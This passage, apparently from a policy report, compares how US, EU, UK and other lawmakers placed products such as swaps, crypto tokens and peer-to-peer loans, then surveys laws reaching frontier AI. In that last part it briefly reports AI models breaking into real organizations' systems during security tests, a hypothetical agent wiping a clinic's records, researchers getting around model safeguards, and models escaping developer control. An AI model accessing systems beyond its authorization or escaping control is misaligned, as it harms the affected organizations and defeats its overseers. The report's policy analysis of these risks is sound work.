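| FTX.com, the main exchange | A Bahamian crypto licence for one of its companies | Nothing until February 2025. Claims up to $50,000 then began to receive about 119 percent of their November 2022 value. Larger claims had received 78 percent by the end of September 2025. |
| FTX US, the American spot exchange | State licences for transmitting money | Same wait and similar terms for small claims. Larger claims had received 95 percent by the end of September 2025. |
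| FTX Japan | Japan's licensing law for crypto exchanges | Full balances, in the tokens or yen they held, from February 21, 2023 |
| LedgerX, the American derivatives exchange | CFTC registration | Full access throughout, as LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy |

The 119 percent payout is less generous than it sounds because the court valued each bitcoin at its price on the day of the bankruptcy filing, about $16,900. A small customer with one bitcoin got about $20,000, but bitcoin cost about $96,000 when those payments began. FTX Japan's customers got their bitcoin back, so they could still hold it when the price rose.

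Japan had written its rules in response to earlier failures. Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that then handled most of the world's Bitcoin trading, collapsed in 2014, and a licensing law took effect in 2017. After thieves took about $530 million of tokens from another exchange, Coincheck, in 2018, Japan tightened the rules. From 2020, exchanges had to put customers' cash in trust, keep at least 95 percent of customers' tokens offline, and hold matching tokens of their own for the rest. When FTX failed, the regulator ordered its Japanese subsidiary to keep its assets in the country. CFTC rules required LedgerX to keep customers' property separate from its own.

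The comparison is limited because LedgerX was small and Bankman-Fried took money from where it was plentiful and easy to move. With more time, he might have raided the supervised units too. A Japanese licence does not always prevent theft either. Hackers took about $300 million of Bitcoin from the licensed exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024, although its parent group covered the loss.

LedgerX was in an old category and FTX Japan in a new one, and customers of both got everything back. The Bahamas had also passed a dedicated law for crypto exchanges in 2020, and one of FTX's main companies held a licence under it. Customers were protected where the company had a duty to keep their assets separate and a regulator checked that it did. FTX therefore reveals little about whether tokens are securities, which the SEC and the industry were arguing over, but it is good evidence that somebody should supervise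 the exchanges that hold them. No federal agency supervised FTX US, where Americans traded, in this role. Bankman-Fried had spent much of 2022 lobbying for a bill that would have given the CFTC the job.

### Licences in New York and Europe

New York created a licence for virtual currency businesses without first deciding what a token was. The "BitLicense", which took effect in June 2015, applies to companies that hold, exchange or issue virtual currency for New Yorkers. A licensed company must hold capital, keep customers' tokens in full, maintain a cybersecurity program and get approval for important new products. At least ten companies, including the exchange Kraken, left the state rather than apply, and New York granted fewer than ten licences in the first three years. In 2020 it added a conditional licence that lets a newcomer start in partnership with an approved firm.

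FTX never got permission to operate in New York, so residents could not open accounts with it. The licence succeeded here, though New Yorkers still lost access to money through other firms. Gemini, a trust company under the same state regulator, offered a program that lent customers' tokens to Genesis, whose affiliate held a BitLicense. Genesis froze withdrawals days after FTX failed, and more than 200,000 customers waited about 18 months to get their tokens back.

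The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation created a similar licence for service providers such as exchanges, brokers and custodians. Its rules applied from December 30, 2024, and existing firms had until July 2026 at the latest to obtain authorization. A provider needs €50,000 to €150,000 of capital, depending on its business. It must keep customers' tokens separate from its own and is liable if it loses them through its own fault. Tokens that count as financial instruments stay under existing securities law, so the EU still needs a test to identify them.

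A licence from one member state is valid in all of them, which encourages firms to choose the easiest regulator. In 2025 the EU's securities authority found that Malta had authorized one provider before resolving significant concerns about it. That December the European Commission proposed that the authority supervise these firms directly.

### Five classes by interpretation

On March 17, 2026, the SEC and the CFTC issued their joint interpretation, which sorts tokens by what they do.

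| Class | What it covers | Examples | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Tokens that people need to use a working crypto network | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Art, game items, meme coins | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | Tickets, memberships, domain names | Ethereum Name Service names | No |
| Stablecoin | Tokens designed to hold a steady value | Payment stablecoins under the GENIUS Act | Not if an approved issuer creates it; otherwise it depends |
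| Digital security | Shares, bonds and similar instruments recorded on a blockchain | Tokenized shares | Yes |

The document names 16 digital commodities that already had futures on CFTC-regulated exchanges, and mentions two more in a footnote. One of those two is LBRY's token, over which the SEC had won its case in 2022. Calling the token a commodity is consistent in theory with the SEC's win, since the case was about how LBRY sold the token, but that distinction did not help LBRY.

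A company can still sell any of the first three kinds through an investment contract. In the SEC's view, this happens when the company persuades people to buy by promising important managerial work that should earn them a profit. The promise must come from the company and reach buyers before or during the sale, so statements by unconnected enthusiasts do not count. The token separates from the contract, and securities law stops applying to it, once buyers can no longer reasonably expect that work to continue. In the storage example, this would happen when the company announced that the network was finished. It would also happen if the company publicly gave up, although buyers could still sue over false statements.

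This is a more sensible answer than either Torres's or Rakoff's, because it is based on what buyers could reasonably expect and not on where they traded. It also depends heavily on what the seller says. A detailed plan with milestones, staff and funding probably creates an investment contract, and a vague one probably does not. Croke Fairchild's *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) calls this a "perverse incentive to disclose less pre-sale". The agencies encourage sellers to describe their plans in detail, but sellers who do are more likely to have to register.

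The definition of a digital commodity also has a weakness. The interpretation calls a network "functional" if people can use its token as designed, then treats every functional network as if it had no central party running it. Many networks work well but still depend on one company.

For most tokens, the result is close to an exclusion. The SEC has said that ordinary trading in them is outside securities law. The CFTC has agreed that some may be commodities, which leaves it able to police fraud but not to make a spot exchange keep customers' tokens separate. State licences fill part of the gap, as they did at FTX US.

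### Regulation Crypto Assets

In August 2026 the SEC proposed two exemptions that would let companies sell tokens through investment contracts without full registration. Under the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), one would allow offerings of up to $5 million over four years, and the other up to $75 million in any 12 months. Sellers would make tailored disclosures, and the rules against fraud and manipulation would still apply. Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from "Regulation by Enforcement"* treats the plan as an admission that the old framework for offerings did not suit tokens.

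The proposal would also give sellers a formal exit, which Blockstack lacked. A company could file a form certifying that it had finished the promised work or permanently stopped it, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026). The proposal would override state registration requirements for these offerings and for some later trading. But it would not define "investment contract", as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes, so the Howey test would still determine who needs an exemption.

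Comments closed on October 20, according to the accounting firm KPMG. States and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw the plan as dangerous, while crypto companies supported it and wanted higher limits (Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*). The objection has some merit, because $75 million a year is a lot for companies that may have no product yet.

### The CLARITY Act

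Only Congress can give the CFTC full authority over spot trading. The House passed a bill to do so in 2024, which the Senate never took up, and passed another, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, with the support of 78 Democrats. The House version would create CFTC licences for "digital commodity" exchanges, brokers and dealers, and would require them to keep customers' assets separate. The SEC would oversee companies raising money for a network until the network was "mature". A network could count as mature only if, among other conditions, no person or group under common control owned 20 percent or more of its tokens.

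The Senate's negotiations got stuck on several points. Banks wanted to stop exchanges from paying rewards on stablecoins, and software developers worried about liability for crimes committed through their programs. Some senators wanted to ban senior officials, including President Trump, from profiting from crypto. On September 13, 2026, Republicans published a 635-page final offer with changed ethics provisions (Ng, 2026, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*). Two days later the bill failed a procedural vote (PYMNTS, 2026, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*), and it remained stalled in early December.

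Passing the bill would not have given the CFTC the means to carry it out. The agency had fewer than 550 employees in February 2026, after losing more than a fifth of its staff since late 2024, and its budget had stayed at around $365 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Bill Languishes in Senate, Leaving Tiny CFTC in Limbo* (2026). The lawyer Stephen Aschettino expected the agency to rely on the National Futures Association for registration and routine examinations. The association is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

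### What a later administration could undo

The March 2026 interpretation took effect on publication, without the SEC first having to propose it and invite comments, and a later commission could withdraw it just as quickly. Companies that had relied on it would then have a good argument against penalties for sales made before the withdrawal, but not for later sales. The interpretation does not bind judges, so a buyer who lost money can still sue and argue that a token sale was an investment contract.

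A formal rule such as Regulation Crypto Assets would last longer, because to repeal it the SEC would have to propose the repeal, answer comments and give reasons that satisfy a court. A court struck down the SEC's rule on indexed annuities because the SEC had not justified it adequately, and the crypto rule, or its repeal, could be struck down on the same ground.

A statute stays until Congress changes it. SEC chairman Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, called legislation "indispensable" because otherwise a "future rogue regulator" could unwind the agency's work. But permanence also makes mistakes harder to correct. The swaps exclusion lasted almost ten years after it became law, while the FCA could correct its peer-to-peer lending rules through its own rulemaking. If the CLARITY Act's 20 percent test turned out to be easy to evade, for example by spreading tokens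 among friendly holders, the agencies could not replace it on their own.

The interpretation may also be harder to reverse than its legal form suggests. Exchanges are listing tokens and investors are buying them because of it, and a commission that withdrew it in 2029 would face millions of holders whose tokens might suddenly lose value. Robertson's theory would predict this kind of entrenchment. Customers would still lack the protection that Japan's rules gave FTX's customers, because no interpretation can create a federal duty to keep their tokens separate.

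## What the financial cases have in common and where they differ

Most crypto tokens have ended up largely outside federal securities law after years of lawsuits. Indexed annuities are outside it too, yet they have needed no rescue, and state insurance regulators have protected their buyers throughout. A product's legal label is therefore only one possible explanation for what happens to it.

The table lists eleven placements. The last column gives the number of years from the first placement to the first major statute or rule adopted in response to the damage.

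| Product | Legal choice | Supervisor that remained | Did firms have to report positions? | Main harm or failure | Years to major repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps (US) | Exclusion, 2000 | Patchy, such as the thrift office at AIG | Not until the end of 2012 | AIG's rescue | 10 |
| Money market funds (US) | Conditional exemption, 1979 | SEC | Yes, but the $1.00 price hid small losses | Runs and rescues in 2008 and 2020 | 31, with more repairs in 2014 and 2023 |
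| Plain ETFs (US) | Conditional exemption, 1992 | SEC | Yes, and daily under the 2019 rule | Brief price gaps in 2015 and 2020 | None needed; general rule after 27 |
| Single-stock futures (US) | New shared category, 2000 | SEC and CFTC | Yes, through exchanges | Hardly anyone traded them | 20, after the main exchange had closed |
| Indexed annuities (US) | Exclusion from securities law, 2010 | State insurance regulators | Insurers reported their reserves | Hidden costs, poor sales practices | 10 |
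| Sports contracts (US) | Existing category (swap), 2025 | CFTC; courts disagree about the states | CFTC staff waived swap reporting; new reports start in 2027 | Almost two years without tailored customer rules | Incomplete |
| Peer-to-peer loans (US) | Existing category (security), 2008 | SEC and states | Yes, loan by loan | Few platforms, patchy access | None |
| Peer-to-peer loans (UK) | New category, 2014 | FCA | Yes, though some platforms had doubtful records | Lendy and other failures | 5 |
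| E-money (EU) | New category, 2000 | National supervisors | Yes | About 20 full licenses by 2008 | 9 |
| Stablecoins (US) | New category, 2025 | Federal and state regulators | Monthly reserve reports | Dispute over rewards | Too early |
| Crypto tokens (US) | Existing category (security), 2017; near-exclusion, 2026 | States, for spot exchanges | No, for spot exchanges | TerraUSD, FTX | None for spot exchanges |

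The years are rough. Congress brought swaps back after ten, for example, but the SEC's half of the repair took effect only after 21.

### The legal choice

Congress excluded both swaps and indexed annuities, and the SEC exempted both money market funds and ETFs. Swaps and money market funds later needed federal rescues, while indexed annuities and ETFs did not. New categories also had mixed results. Britain's new category attracted dozens of lending platforms, but single-stock futures never attracted much trading. The choice of option did not predict the result in these cases.

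Two of the new categories fit the trilemma of Yadav and Brummer, in which regulators can achieve at most two of three goals: clear rules, safe markets and innovation. The first e-money directive was strict and drew few firms. Britain's first peer-to-peer rules were light and left Lendy's customers carrying too much risk.

The choice also determines who can correct a mistake. The FCA and the SEC could rewrite their own rules, while changing the rules for swaps and e-money required legislation. This power did not consistently make the agencies faster. The FCA took five years and the SEC took 31, while legislators took ten years for swaps and nine for e-money. The SEC cannot amend a rule if three of its five commissioners vote against the change.

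### Whether anyone could see the danger and act

Swaps and FTX best support this explanation. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. The Commission also found that AIG had sold its swaps without initial collateral, capital reserves or hedging, and that deregulation had made this possible (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011). FTX's customers fared far better in the units where a regulator checked that the firm kept customer property separate.

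*Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel 2015), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls it "demonstrably false" that the swaps market contributed to the crisis because it was unregulated. The objection has some force for the banks that dealt in most swaps, since federal agencies supervised them, but much less for AIG, whose federal supervisor specialized in mortgage lenders. GAO's *Systemic Risk* (2009) listed activities and institutions outside regulators' direct view as one of three reasons the financial system had become more fragile.

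Authority alone did not prevent harm, though. The Commission concluded that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Federal Reserve could have set standards for risky mortgages, for example. The SEC had full authority over money market funds before both runs, and the FCA had approved Lendy less than a year before it collapsed.

Regulators also tend to wait for harm even when they are watching closely. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) summarizes a study by the law professor Doug Sarro of how Canadian securities regulators supervised crypto trading platforms. Sarro found that the regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled those of ordinary securities trading, or on harm serious enough to draw public attention to their inaction.

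Paech argues that regulators must set up reporting duties in advance to get the information they need. The Archegos case supports this, but the CFTC's early trouble with its swap data shows that the information also has to be usable. A supervisor with data and authority seems almost necessary for avoiding a large loss, but is clearly not sufficient. The evidence doesn't show that one is strictly necessary, because interest-rate swaps, by far the largest part of the excluded market, did not bring down AIG.

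### Whether the rules fitted the risk

In most of the disappointing cases, the rules addressed the wrong problem. Money market fund rules restricted what a fund could buy but did little about the advantage of withdrawing first. Requiring peer-to-peer loans to be registered in the United States produced many filings but left lenders' rights in a platform's bankruptcy unclear. The margin on single-stock futures protected the options market more than it protected futures traders. By contrast, the duty to keep customers' tokens separate from a firm's own assets directly addressed what went wrong at FTX.

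E-money is the awkward case. The EU's 2009 rules had the right target, but British e-money firms that failed were still missing most of their customers' money, which suggests that even well-targeted rules need enforcement.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anybody can name a product's real risk after it fails. The explanation is useful only if someone could have named the risk beforehand. SEC staff in 1977, Born in 1998 and some respondents to the FCA's first peer-to-peer proposals each pointed to roughly the danger that later arose.

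But lawmakers hear many warnings, and some are about harms that never happen. The SEC's fears about single-stock futures helped keep them banned for 18 years, and almost nobody wanted to trade them once the ban ended. Legislators in 1998 had no sure way to know whether Born's warning would turn out the same way.

### Whether the market was already too big

Robertson argues that regulators' options shrink as a market grows. He therefore expected the latest reform of money market funds to be incremental, and it was. The same seems to be happening with crypto tokens.

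Swaps don't fit the pattern, because they were by far the largest market in the table and Congress still imposed clearing, reporting and collateral requirements on them in 2010. Small markets weren't reliably easier either, as regulators found with money market funds in the 1970s and later with single-stock futures.

Who stands to lose from a change seems to matter more than the market's size in dollars, and a crisis can overcome even strong opposition. But laws made in a crisis have their own faults. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarizes Yale law professor Roberta Romano's argument that Congress gave agencies impossible deadlines in Dodd-Frank so that it could look active while avoiding blame for the eventual rules. Agencies had missed 104 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary.

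### Wide, narrow and shared definitions

A wide definition covers products nobody has thought of yet, including some it shouldn't. The 2010 definition of a swap let exchanges sell bets on football games nationwide, and the CFTC then had to write several rules to deal with the side effects. The main drawback of the Howey test is uncertainty for sellers.

The EU's DLT Pilot Regime shows how a narrow definition can exclude much of a market. Since March 2023, it has let firms seek exemptions from securities rules so they can trade and settle tokenized securities on distributed ledgers (shared records such as blockchains). The regime covers only shares in companies worth less than €500 million, simple bond issues below €1 billion and funds of less than €500 million. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), most tokenized products are structured notes and certificates, whose value depends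 on some other asset, and the regime excludes them.

ESMA (2025), the EU's securities authority, reported that national regulators had authorized three operators by the end of May 2025. One of them, 360X, had not started trading and had asked for no exemptions, so it is hard to see what the regime was testing in its case. Besides the narrow list, the obstacles included ledgers that do not connect with each other and conflicting national laws on issuing tokens. Still, a newer British scheme, which lets regulators waive more rules, attracted Euroclear, HSBC and JPMorgan, according to Ledger Insights' *EU to update DLT Pilot Regime in December. Plans to discuss MiCA*.

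Shared definitions cause delays, as they did for single-stock futures. Dodd-Frank avoided some of this by splitting swaps between the CFTC and the SEC, but CFTC-registered dealers were reporting trades almost nine years before the SEC's rules took effect. Handing a product entirely to one competent supervisor, as happened with indexed annuities, seems to work better than either arrangement.

### Reviews, expiry dates and sandboxes

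Lawmakers who expect to get a definition wrong can schedule a review. The law behind the European pilot required ESMA to report by March 2026, and ESMA reported nine months early. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to cover all financial instruments, abolish the caps on individual products and raise the limit for each operator to €100 billion. Taylor Wessing expects a final agreement by the end of 2027, almost five years after the regime began. ESMA had advised moving the rules into permanent law, but the Commission instead proposed another report, due in 2030.

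The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* examined review clauses in four policy departments, none of them responsible for finance. Of 34 recent laws, 32 had a review clause. The Commission delivered 69 of 85 reviews late, and the average delay across the sample was just over a year. Of 88 completed reviews, 79 set out next steps. But the European Parliament reacted within six months to only 17 of 77 reports, and the Council, which represents national governments, to 27. Legislators can use a report later, so these reaction figures probably understate the reports' influence.

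The auditors also give an example of an unused review. In November 2013, the Commission acknowledged in a review that the official vehicle emissions test might not reflect real driving. Two months later, the analysis for a new emissions law did not take this into account. The "Dieselgate" emissions scandal broke in September 2015.

A sunset date goes further, because a law or agency expires unless legislators renew it. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes a study of American states, covering 1963 to 2022 according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Sunsets worked best when legislators had to act to renew something and might otherwise let it lapse, but without those conditions the dates became symbolic. Quandt works for the institute, which is an advocacy group, and the study is not about finance. Legislators also have other motives, and the Mercatus Center's *Sunset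 Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* describes sunset reviews mainly as a way of keeping agencies in line.

Romano, in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, wants sunset dates and experiments to become standard practice in financial legislation, so that lawmakers can measure and correct their errors. In the few financial examples, however, expiry dates have mostly given way:

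- South Korea limited sandbox exemptions to four years, then added up to 18 months so that services would not have to stop if the laws were still unrevised, according to Asia Business Daily's *Extension of Financial Regulation Sandbox Special Period*.
- The European pilot's six-year limit put firms off joining, and the Commission now proposes to drop it.
- Congress's 1998 limit on the CFTC's power over swaps did expire on schedule, and within two years Congress had replaced it with a permanent exclusion.

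The effect of an expiry date also depends on what expires. Customers lose protection when a protective rule lapses, but when an exclusion lapses, the ordinary law applies again and the industry has to ask for a renewal. A five-year limit on the swaps exclusion would have forced a vote in 2005, although Congress would probably have renewed the exclusion because credit default swaps had not yet caused a disaster.

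Sandboxes are supposed to teach regulators which rules to change, and South Korea has published the most useful figures on whether they do. Two years after launching its sandbox, the country's Financial Services Commission had admitted 139 services, according to its *Meaningful Improvements in Financial Services Made Possible by Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2021). Of 68 rules under consideration for change, it had improved 14 and was preparing changes to 22 more. That is a respectable rate, but it is the regulator's own count, and nobody knows how many of the changes would have happened without the sandbox.

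The Korean sandbox later became slower and less open to newcomers. It has made 1,072 designations since 2019, according to Herald Business. But a review of the rules typically came three years and nine months after a service started, just before its four-year exemption ran out (Lee, DigitalToday, June 2026). Fintech start-ups fell from 56 percent of the firms admitted in 2019 to 7 percent in 2025. The regulator now plans to begin reviews after as little as one year.

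Other countries had trouble attracting firms to their sandboxes or finding a use for them. Australia's sandbox attracted one company in seven months, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2022). The government then doubled the testing period to two years and admitted more products. Morocco's central bank studied the idea and rejected it, partly because firms that passed the trial might still have had to wait for new legislation. An international network of regulators received 38 applications for a shared trial, and two firms reached live testing.

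Allen finds good evidence that sandboxes help the firms inside them. For example, economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British participants raised more capital. There is much less evidence that sandboxes improve regulation. Firms volunteer for them, so regulators learn nothing about companies that insist the law doesn't apply to them, as swap dealers did in the 1990s and crypto exchanges did in the 2010s.

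### How far eleven cases can go

Eleven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The SEC or the CFTC was involved in eight of them. Congress based the 2010 swap definition on the 2000 exclusion, and a stock exchange developed the first American ETF after a court blocked the exchange's earlier product. The table also overrepresents failures and includes no product that lawmakers regulated out of existence.

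There is no untouched comparison group either. The nearest substitutes are comparisons between FTX's different units, between prime and government money market funds, and between AIG and the bond insurers, but in each one something besides the law differed. Lawmakers also decide where to place a product for reasons connected with the outcome. They are more likely to exclude a product that rich and well-organized firms already use, and those firms can make the exclusion hard to undo.

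The conclusions depend heavily on a few rows. If Michel is right about swaps, the argument that somebody must be able to see and act rests mostly on FTX, which was a fraud. The repair times are fragile too, since the gap for swaps would have been longer if the housing market had collapsed in 2012. With those cautions, the record supports some conditional rules:

- If lawmakers exclude a product without leaving a supervisor who can demand reports and impose duties, serious losses can build up unseen. An excluded market that stayed large and unsupervised for decades without serious harm would count against this, and some may exist that nobody has studied.
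- If a product promises a fixed value on demand, rules on the quality of its assets will not stop a run unless someone other than the remaining customers absorbs the losses. Prime money market funds will test this in the next panic, because they now charge departing investors but still hold no capital.
- If regulators don't yet know a product's main risk, a conditional exemption with public data teaches them more than an exclusion does. ETFs are the only strong example, and plain ETFs may just have been a safe product.
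- If two agencies must agree before either can change a rule, expect delay. Weak demand may explain single-stock futures equally well.
- If an exemption has an expiry date, legislators or regulators will probably extend it once the service has customers. One regulator that let a popular exemption lapse on time would weaken this rule considerably, given how few examples there are.

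## Which laws already reach frontier AI

American lawmakers have not excluded frontier AI from general law, and Congress has not created a legal category for it. Developers are therefore subject to existing laws on negligence, consumer protection, hacking and exports, plus new statutes in a few states. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models. In July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests, and few of these laws clearly required it to tell a regulator.

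### Negligence and product liability

Suppose a clinic lets an AI agent manage its appointments and the agent wipes the records. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the clinic must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. Courts rarely order precautions in advance, so negligence law influences companies beforehand mainly because they and their insurers want to avoid paying damages. Many states bar claims for purely financial loss when an accident injured nobody and damaged no physical property. The clinic would then mostly depend on its contract with the developer, which probably limits what the developer has to pay.

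Product liability is stricter, because the seller of a defective product pays for injuries even if it was careful. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over a teenager's suicide, but the parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled. A revised EU directive defines software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company could not use it if a model damaged its systems.

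### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely advertised its model as unable to act without permission would be deceiving its customers. A practice can also be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, unless its benefits outweigh the injury. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach.

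The FTC can also demand documents and testimony without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The agency can learn a great deal this way, but it cannot require a developer to test a model or get a license before releasing it.

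### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. A criminal who uses a model to break into a bank has that intent, but a developer whose model accesses outside computers during a test usually does not, and prosecutors cannot charge the model. Victims can sue if they lost at least $5,000, but in 2001 Congress barred such suits over negligently designed software. That bar makes sense for ordinary bugs, but it might also protect an AI developer whose model did the hacking.

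### Export controls on a released model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

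Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal grounds. Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found several steps without precedent:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
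- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its own published opinions had treated remote access to software differently.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have that power already.

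On June 26 Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. According to DW, it lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

The result resembles one of the SEC's conditional exemptions, but the SEC worked out its conditions through public applications and, eventually, general rules. Commerce negotiated with one company in less than three weeks, under a statute about foreign access. Commerce acted before any known attack, and none of the other general laws lets a regulator do that so quickly. The same power would be poorly suited to a model that was dangerous only when Americans used it.

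### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates most AI systems by how people use them. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, and the European Commission can designate other models as well. A developer whose model passes the training threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks.

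Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These are the broadest powers to act before harm occurs in any of the laws described here.

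The Act excludes AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer may therefore keep its most capable model in-house for months before most of the duties clearly apply.

Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official technical standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

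The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have run late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards companies would need, and published the first standard in October 2026. Lawmakers meanwhile amended the Act to delay the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only bought itself time. The delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models. The SEC's half of the swap rules ran late in much the same way.

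### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's wording closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

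| | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a Commission decision | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers above $500 million in annual revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
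| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

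SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must describe in a framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Brookings, the framework must cover governance, cybersecurity and independent assessments, and the developer must update it every year. The developer must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, usually every three months (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). That duty covers the period before release, which the EU Act mostly leaves out. The law also protects employees who warn about these dangers (CalMatters, 2025).

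California's attorney general can penalize a developer for failing to publish a framework or for breaking its own promises, but the state does not decide whether the framework is good enough. A company that makes vague promises therefore has a lower risk of being penalized. Crypto sellers have the same incentive to be vague under the SEC's 2026 interpretation.

California legislators narrowed the bill's definition of a reportable incident before passing it. An Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Under the final law, a developer generally has to report a model escaping its control only if somebody dies or is injured. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill and dropped liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

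The law includes a process for correcting its gaps. From January 1, 2027, the state must publish anonymized annual reports on incidents and review its definitions of covered models and developers every year, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But the reports can cover only what developers must submit, so they will contain little about incidents below the threshold.

New York gave oversight of frontier AI to its Department of Financial Services, which runs the BitLicense. The department is used to examining companies, unlike California's Office of Emergency Services.

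### The White House accord

President Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He led the SEC when it adopted its general rule for ETFs.

The accord's four commitments had no dates until early December, when the White House published a schedule, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

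The companies have no deadline for finishing the audits, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they face no penalty for missing the dates. If a company publicly promised an audit and never arranged one, the FTC could perhaps treat the promise as deceptive, which would give the accord a little legal force.

The federal government also has a testing center in the Commerce Department, but its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A financial regulator that dependent on the president would struggle to convince the public that its findings were impartial.

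### Anthropic's test incidents

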